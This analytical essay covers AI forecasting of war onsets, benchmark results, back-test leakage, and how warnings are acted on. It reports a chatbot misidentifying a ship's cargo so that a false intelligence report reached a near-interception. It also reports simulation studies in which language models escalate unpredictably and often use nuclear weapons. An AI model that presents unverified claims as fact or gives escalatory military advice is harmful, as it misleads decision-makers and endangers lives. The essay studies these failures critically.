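A model given only a country's name could do little more than sort countries into categories. GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023, according to *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), and the test months run from September 2023 to February 2026. For nearly all of those months, GPT-4o had no information that could distinguish one from the next. The best available forecast was therefore the country's usual rate of escalation, and converting an unchanging probability into a yes or no produces the same answer every time. Probabilities would have been more informative. A steady 23 per cent for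 Somalia and 1 per cent for Poland would have been sensible forecasts.

The regression had much more information. It was trained on 968 earlier cases of the same task, with known outcomes. It was also given recent death counts, including the two-week baseline used to define an escalation. Suppose a country usually has 100 deaths every two weeks. If the last two weeks had 60, a return to 100 counts as an escalation, but if they had 150, it counts as a fall. A regression given the baseline can learn this pattern without predicting any change in the war itself.

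The second round did not remove this advantage. Nemkova writes that the regression beat GPT-4o with "the same ACLED data", but the language models got counts of events, not deaths, and those counts stopped before the 30-day period that the regression used. Nemkova acknowledges that better evidence might have helped the models.

When GPT-4o was given the event counts, only about one in six of its warnings was right, whereas one in five random warnings would have been. The difference may be due to chance, but the counts clearly did not help. The result is still worrying, because a hurried analyst might paste this kind of evidence, a short trend in raw numbers, into a chatbot.

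The result for heavily covered countries deserves little weight because it rests on only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. Belarus and Poland had none. GPT-4o answered "no" every time and was right in 115 of the 120 cases. The regression predicted all five escalations but also raised 17 false alarms. Both language models also date from 2024, so these scores are not a guide to what a model released in late 2026 can do.

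### More evidence and second thoughts

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), gave the models richer evidence. It tested GPT-4 and Llama-2 on Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran from 2020 to 2024. The models had to classify the coming month as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimate the number of deaths. They did this once from memory and once with a summary of three months of news, measures of the news's tone and twelve weeks of death counts.

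The added evidence improved some forecasts and worsened others. GPT-4's average error for monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The printed results also contain mistakes. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without the evidence, although the text describes an improvement, and a block of Israeli results appears under both models. The study therefore supports little beyond its general finding that retrieved news helps in some places and not in others. The models' training data probably also covered much of the test period, which would have helped the forecasts made from memory.

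Another possible remedy is to have the model review its first answer. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with Llama-3.3-70B on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model received ACLED statistics, economic indicators, news topics and the forecasts of two machine learning models, and had to predict whether deaths would rise by more than 30 per cent in the next two weeks.

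In the most elaborate version, the model first classified the kind of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources. A program then sent it a matching instruction, for example, to compare the sources one by one. As a control, the researchers also tried choosing the kind at random.

| Method | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39% | 0.278 |
| General reflection | 51% | 0.296 |
| Instruction for a random kind of uncertainty | 59% | 0.338 |
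| Instruction matched to the uncertainty | 68% | 0.379 |

Nemkova and Indukuri present the matched instructions as a promising design but caution that their advantage over random ones was not statistically significant. The gain looks even smaller against a simple baseline. Escalation followed in 21 per cent of the cases, so always predicting it would give an F1 of 0.347. Three of the four methods score below that, and the best method's confidence interval, 0.322 to 0.436, includes it. The improvement came mainly from warning more often, with precision rising only from about 22 to 26 per cent.

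The probabilities did not improve. After calibration, every method had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. Forecasting 21 per cent for every case would also score 0.166, so the calibrated probabilities were no more useful than the base rate. GPT-4o did even worse with a single answer, identifying only one of the 65 escalations. In a further test on 12 other countries, neither kind of reflection was significantly better than a single answer.

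### Live tournaments on general questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that releases 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program writes the others from regularly updated datasets, including ACLED. In the first round, in 2024, the best language model did clearly worse than "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

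The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

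The human scores in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

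Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price and can score well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. After correction for the number of comparisons, it found none that demonstrably beat the price, and the superforecasters did not beat it either.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI agents answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026, when a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 means equal performance. In the second quarter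 of 2025, it was −20.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places. By the summer season they held six, and the gap between the teams had shrunk to 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither season's gap is statistically significant. In a separate Metaculus contest open to the public, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

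These strong results make it unsafe to generalise from GPT-4o's failures. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI to have won the contest over ordinary forecasting questions and asks how far that success extends to other kinds of question.

### How much of this concerns war?

Neither tournament publishes a separate score for conflict questions. Metaculus included questions on geopolitics and nuclear risks in spring 2026, but its analysis splits the results only by answer type, such as yes-or-no or numeric.

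ForecastBench has many conflict questions. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions in the benchmark's original question bank, but each round draws equally from nine sources, so only about one in nine of its basic questions would come from ACLED. One example from Karger and colleagues is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that dataset questions suit language models because looking up figures and working out base rates helps to answer them. These skills are useful for the kind of forecast that ACLED's own alert system makes, but predicting a change in a monthly count is different from predicting the start of a war in a quiet country.

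An average over many topics would also hide a difference in skill at forecasting onsets. Suppose one of 500 questions concerns a war that later breaks out. One forecaster gives it a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 2 per cent. The first has given a much better warning, but if their other forecasts are identical, their average Brier scores differ by only 0.0003.

The bots' instructions may also matter. In its prompt, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions and prevents many false alarms, but it also pushes the model towards forecasting continued peace, when a warning system most needs to detect when peace will break down.

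*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing language models on a new war, one that began after their training cutoffs. The researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, news articles from the weeks before and after the Israeli and US attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. For 27 February, they asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran. Most of the models treated the military build-up as a sign that open conflict was close, and Claude's answer described the build-up as "not merely signaling".

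The models agreed less when the researchers asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight than Claude did to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, and rated diplomacy as more likely. A warning based on these models would therefore have depended partly on which of two closely related questions an official asked.

Li and colleagues meant to study how the models reason, not to benchmark them, and their study can't establish a success rate. They chose the turning points after the war had started, so the study includes no military build-ups that ended peacefully, and the models had no chance to raise a false alarm. The forecast came one day before the attack, when the build-up was already front-page news. The articles also seem to contain later information. In an answer for 28 February, Claude discusses the appointment of Mojtaba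 Khamenei as supreme leader, which the paper's own timeline dates to 3 March.

### Why back-tests prove little

Researchers can test a statistical model on past years by leaving those years out of its training data. They can't do this with a finished language model whose training text includes news reports, histories and encyclopaedia articles about those years. For example, a 2026 model asked to estimate the chance, as of January 2022, that Russia would invade Ukraine has already been trained on accounts of the invasion. This is data leakage, as in the civil war studies, but researchers can't fix it by rerunning a few lines of code.

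Suppose a back-test covers 1,000 country-months and ten war onsets. A model with no knowledge of the outcomes would catch two onsets and raise 18 false alarms, giving it a precision of 10 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent. A model that remembered some outcomes from its training data might catch five more onsets and avoid 12 of the false alarms because it associates those months with peace. Its precision would then be 54 per cent and its recall 70 per cent. In live use, they would fall back to 10 and 20 per cent.

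Telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge predates the question's cutoff. In a review of the evidence, Metaculus cites a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

Searches are a second source of leakage for agents. A search engine may give a page the wrong date or return an old article that an editor has since updated. Restricting searches to earlier dates therefore reduces leakage but may not stop it.

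One check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) did this for forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff, the AUCs of four models fell by 0.14 to 0.24, and two were no longer clearly better than guessing.

Such a fall does not prove leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that models can do better on earlier questions simply because they know more about the world near their cutoff. Four leading models showed this pattern on questions that all resolved after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorised the answers. The paper also indicates that leakage is worst for outcomes that surprised forecasters at the time and that the training text covered well. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and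 Hamas's attack of October 2023 fit that description. They are among the first cases that anyone would choose for a back-test, but a high score on them would be almost worthless as evidence of forecasting skill.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of how well a late-2026 model forecasts the onset of war would cover every country at peace, because a list of known crises leaves out most of the possible false alarms. Every month, the forecasters would publish a dated probability of an outbreak for each country. The organisers would define an outbreak in advance and use a human-coded record, such as UCDP's, to determine whether one occurred.

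The organisers should test the same model from memory alone, with a fixed package of evidence, and as an agent, to show what each addition contributes. They should compare it with each country's base rate, a regression trained on the task, the forecasts of VIEWS and ConflictForecast, and a group of people, all using the same data up to the same day. Conflictology would be too easy to beat because it assigns no risk to countries that have long been at peace.

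The main obstacle is that few wars break out. Mueller and Rauh found a monthly risk of about 0.2 per cent after ten years of peace. At that rate, 100 countries would have between two and three outbreaks a year, or about 24 over a decade. A model that predicted 12 of them would have a recall of 50 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 30 to 70 per cent, and developers would have replaced it many times by the end of the decade.

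Replaying archived news, as Ye and colleagues do, lets researchers immediately test a model on everything that has happened since its cutoff. But if the cutoff was five months ago, those 100 countries would provide about one outbreak. Using provinces instead of countries, or including countries with only two years of peace, would provide more cases, but would also make outbreaks easier to predict from recent violence nearby. Organisers could also compare the forecast probabilities across all countries instead of counting hits, which would make use of months without outbreaks too.

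A less ambitious test could start immediately. The organisers would give an agent the latest VIEWS and ConflictForecast estimates for each peaceful country and let it revise them after reading the news. If its revisions usually moved the probabilities in the right direction, the agent would be useful to a warning system even before anyone knew whether it could forecast wars on its own.

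## Acting on warnings: aid triggers, nuclear alarm and military chatbots

An official who has a reliable probability of war still has to decide what to do about it. Economists and weather forecasters use a simple test for such choices, the cost–loss rule. Acting pays if

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would avert if the event happened.

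### What a false alarm costs

A model with a precision of 8.3 per cent is right in about one of every twelve warnings. Suppose early action averts $10 million of harm each time a war does break out.

| | Aid costing a twentieth of the loss | A step costing a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability needed to act | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of acting on twelve warnings | $6 million | $24 million |
| Loss averted (one war) | $10 million | $10 million |
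| Result | $4 million gained | $14 million lost |

Eleven of the twelve aid deliveries go to countries where no war begins. The aid is still worth its cost, but the more expensive step is not.

A warning is useful only if it changes a decision. If the risk is 0.1 per cent in countries without a warning and 8.3 per cent in countries with one, a step that costs less than 0.1 per cent of the loss is worth taking everywhere, and a step that costs more than 8.3 per cent isn't worth taking anywhere. The model helps only with steps whose cost falls between those two figures.

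L is easy to get wrong because it includes only the damage that the action would prevent. If the aid works half the time, L falls to $5 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and the warning no longer justifies even the cheap option. The large estimates of savings from prevention also depend heavily on how often prevention is assumed to work.

The rule also assumes that acting cannot cause the event. Flour in a warehouse frightens nobody, but bombers on alert might. If acting on a false alarm has a probability r of starting a war that does damage D, acting pays only if

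pL > C + (1 − p) × r × D

Suppose a war would do 100 units of damage. An alert would itself do 1 unit of damage, but would reduce the war's damage by 20 units if an attack came. With no risk of provocation, the alert is worthwhile if the probability of attack is above 5 per cent. If one false alert in fifty starts a war, the threshold rises to 13.6 per cent. At an 8.3 per cent probability of attack, even a one-in-a-hundred chance that a false alert starts a war makes the alert a mistake. An aid agency can therefore use a forecast that would be dangerous for a military headquarters to act on.

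### How aid agencies and governments use VIEWS

The VIEWS team knows little about how its forecasts are used. PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), which covers 2025, was written for the Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which gave the project $700,000. It names the British, German and Canadian governments as users and reports that several organisations in crisis areas include the forecasts in the material they use to make decisions. But because of political sensitivities, the team has "no means to know exactly what role the VIEWS forecasts play".

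Some of the governments' involvement is in research. The German and Canadian projects that PRIO describes are prediction competitions, and neither used VIEWS forecasts operationally.

The fund also asked the team to rate its own results from 1 to 5. The team gave itself a 3 for informing funding decisions and another 3 for making aid faster or better targeted, but said both times that it could not tell. It gave itself a 5 for strengthening its partners' ability to act early, but the only evidence it offered was that VIEWS is free and the leading public system. In 2025 more than 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data from the UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange, which shows interest in the data but not whether it influenced any decisions.

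The team's work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is the exception. They are trying to write a protocol that feeds the forecasts into decisions automatically. The plans include a conflict index for a fund that pays for action before a food crisis, and a situation room that issues warnings. The team has also worked on parametric insurance, which pays out when an index crosses an agreed threshold, without a damage assessment.

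With automatic payment, money can arrive before officials finish debating, and anyone can check afterwards whether the trigger was right. But the forecast's weaknesses carry over to the payments. A fund that paid out for every country with a VIEWS forecast of at least 1,500 deaths in 2026 would have paid for Nigeria and Pakistan, but not for Lebanon, the clearest miss in that year's forecasts. The trigger would also miss massacres of civilians, which VIEWS does not forecast, and a single mistaken report could release money.

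Most warnings have no such protocol. Schvitz and colleagues report that speakers at the European Commission's 2025 workshop blamed the gap between warning and action partly on a shortage of money for early action and partly on policymakers' resistance to algorithmic decisions. In a survey of policymakers for the workshop, most respondents used quantitative data regularly, but few used AI tools. They lacked access, training and time, and they doubted the quality of the data. Some of that resistance is reasonable, given how many warnings are false.

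The subject came up again at the Data for Peace conference in Stockholm in June 2026. *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, published by the Center on International Cooperation that September, asks whether the field is closing the gap between warning and action, and what trust, accountability and political will that would take. It also asks whom early warning systems serve. People in the places VIEWS forecasts have little say in the system, whose team rated the involvement of local and national actors at 2 out of 5.

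A better model would solve only part of the problem, because an official with no budget, mandate or plan will not act even on a correct warning.

### RYaN: a warning system that looked for one answer

The opposite danger is that a government takes its warning system too seriously. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint programme to look for the preparations, called RYaN from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

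The best-known American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in February 1990 and the US government declassified in 2015. It describes a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power using some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors. The model set American power at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60, preferred 70, and considered anything below 40 dangerous. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

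At best, that number measured how well placed the United States would be if it wanted to attack, not how likely it was to attack. Nobody could test RYaN's thresholds because no nuclear power had ever attacked another, whereas the Political Instability Task Force had 117 onsets to fit its model to.

The second part of the programme relied on people. Moscow gave its officers stationed abroad a list of signs to watch for, and a later version had 292 entries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Gordievsky recalled that officers sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.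 Analysts in Moscow could then read those reports as confirmation.

This reporting bias is unusual because the warning system itself created the demand for bad news. A count of lit windows also means little without a base rate, which an officer who starts counting during a tense month doesn't have.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US air force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert. The board thought he was right, but that he had acted on instinct, without understanding how worried Moscow might be. It concluded that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

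A simple calculation shows why restraint mattered. Suppose each side initially puts the chance of an attack by the other at 1 per cent, and believes a rise in the other's readiness is three times as likely before an attack as at other times.

| Steps seen by an analyst | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |

Each estimate is correct if the steps are independent evidence of the other side's intentions. They aren't independent evidence if each step is a response to the analyst's own side, and two governments that both want peace can then come to expect war. Perroots's advice stopped the sequence early.

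Analysts and historians disagree about how far along the sequence the two sides were. In a 1984 estimate, US intelligence judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, a view the 1990 board strongly criticised. Historians have since moved back towards the estimate. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that it did not bring war close. Mark Kramer came to a similar conclusion from the Politburo's records.

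The sceptics probably have the better evidence on Able Archer, since the board relied heavily on intelligence reporting and had no access to Soviet files. If the sceptics are right, it is reassuring that Soviet leaders did not leave the decision to RYaN. But RYaN was still a poor system, because its indicators pointed towards an attack that never came and its designers gave it no way to report reassuring evidence.

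### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and a chatbot had helped produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive based on four anonymous sources.

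Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence:

1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
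4. The report circulated, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

The third step may have done as much damage as the second. Readers know to be careful with an answer they can see came from a chatbot, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources, so a commander would see no reason to ask how it was made.

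*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) points out in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

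One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and US warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

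The *Yinhe* also shows that intelligence agencies can get a ship's cargo wrong without a chatbot. AI can produce such errors much faster, and they are hard to avoid when the cargo being sought is rare. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear components, and a system recognises every such cargo but misidentifies one in 1,000 of the others. It will make about ten false reports for every true one, even though it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. False reports will seldom arise when an analyst checks a few ships by hand, but they will be constant when a program reads every manifest in the Gulf.

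The simple cost–loss rule is also unsafe for a step like an interception. Boarding the ship may stop a weapons programme if the report is right, but if it is wrong, armed Americans are on a Chinese ship for no reason in the middle of a war. A commander cannot weigh these outcomes when the report states the cargo as a fact, without a probability.

CNN found that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use different systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but they did not prevent this report from reaching people who acted on it. Access to chatbots is also growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a chatbot portal that already offered Gemini.

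### Automation bias

Keeping a person in charge, the usual remedy for such errors, works only if that person checks the chatbot's reports. Suppose a chatbot makes an error in 5 of every 100 reports, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors in the reports they examine. If the reviewer examines every report, one error per 100 reports gets through. If the reviewer examines one report in ten and approves the rest unread, an average of 4.6 errors get through, compared with 5 if there were no reviewer.

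Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who is most prone to it. Participants made a first attempt to identify military aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

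People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it and tended to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. Among those who knew the most, this over-reliance levelled off. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they switched their answers.

The participants were ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake, so these effects may differ in size among trained officers. The curve is still worrying, because a short introductory course and a login may put an analyst at its worst point. It would also fit the European policymakers who hardly use AI tools and distrust them. The workshop suggested an easy chatbot to make forecasts more accessible, but giving them one could move them from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

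People sometimes overrule a machine when the stakes are high. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles. A commander who reads a machine's report that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts usually has no such reason of his own to doubt it.

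### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship incident misread evidence. A language model could also give bad advice about what to do next, and researchers have tested for this by having models act as governments in fictional crises.

In the best-known experiment, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

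Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and found that their responses differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The advice a ministry receives could therefore depend on which company's model it uses.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether ordinary users could reduce the problem. They repeated the first experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

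| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Model told to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model told to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Facts about escalation made little difference, but an instruction to think about avoiding it reduced violent actions by more than 80 per cent. It also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare, at roughly six across the ten original runs. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

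Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results don't support a claim that broad. They tested one small model in one scenario that began without a crisis. They also acknowledge that the score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that surrendered on the first day would score very well. The experiment also shows that one sentence in the prompt can halve a model's tendency toward war, and another sentence could presumably increase it. An official who wants to hear that a strike is justified may prompt the model to give that answer without realizing it.

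These models are now old, but tests of newer ones have not settled the matter. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose to give way, though they did sometimes reduce the level of violence. The models reasoned skilfully about deception and each other's credibility, so greater ability did not by itself make them cautious.

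Such games may not reveal much about a real crisis. Nobody dies in them, the designer decides which actions are available, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction, where a nuclear threat early in the story tends to have consequences later. A high rate of nuclear use in 21 games is not an estimate of what the same model would advise a minister. Unlike a forecast, a war game cannot be scored against a real outcome.

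In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models agreed on much of the broad strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with each other far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a reason not to use such a simulation to predict how a particular foreign leader will react.

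If small changes in the model, the temperature or the wording can change the advice this much, a single answer from a single model is a weak basis for an irreversible decision.

### The case for AI support

Unaided human judgement is not safe either. Analysts misjudged the *Yinhe*, and officers filled RYaN's files with reports they did not believe. A fair test would compare a staff using AI with the same staff working without it, but hardly anyone has published such a comparison.

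The strongest arguments for using language models are their speed and breadth. They can read far more reports, in more languages, than any staff could. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public information with notes on its sources. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's technology chief, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of real insight but also of making things up. Elbaum and Panter add that planners can simulate many more crises with models than with people, which may reveal a possibility that a tired staff would have missed.

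US officials also argue that they cannot risk falling behind a rival such as China, according to CNN's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). This is a good reason to learn to use AI well, but a weaker one for putting it into service before anyone can verify its output, because acting faster on a false report gains nothing. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, November 2026) described AI's promise for the US services as huge but found that some early results had not lived up to the hype.

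AI might also restrain people. Chinese researchers have built a system that helps coastguard commanders judge whether another vessel is passing through, fishing or deliberately harassing them. Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero* reports that in simulations the system cut the risk of the coastguard vessel using lethal weapons from 0.3 per cent to zero. It addresses the right problem, since misread intentions make false alarms at sea dangerous. But the fall to zero is weak evidence that the system works, because the risk was so low to begin with. If the risk stayed at 0.3 per cent, 1,000 simulated encounters would still produce no use of weapons about one time in twenty, and 300 encounters about two times in five.

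A model can also check human work by searching for evidence against a conclusion, listing innocent explanations for a suspicious cargo, or identifying when three reports come from one source. Having a second model review the first is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. It is more useful to require the system to quote the exact line of the manifest or intercept behind each claim about a cargo. A second analyst could then compare the two in a few minutes, before any aircraft took off.
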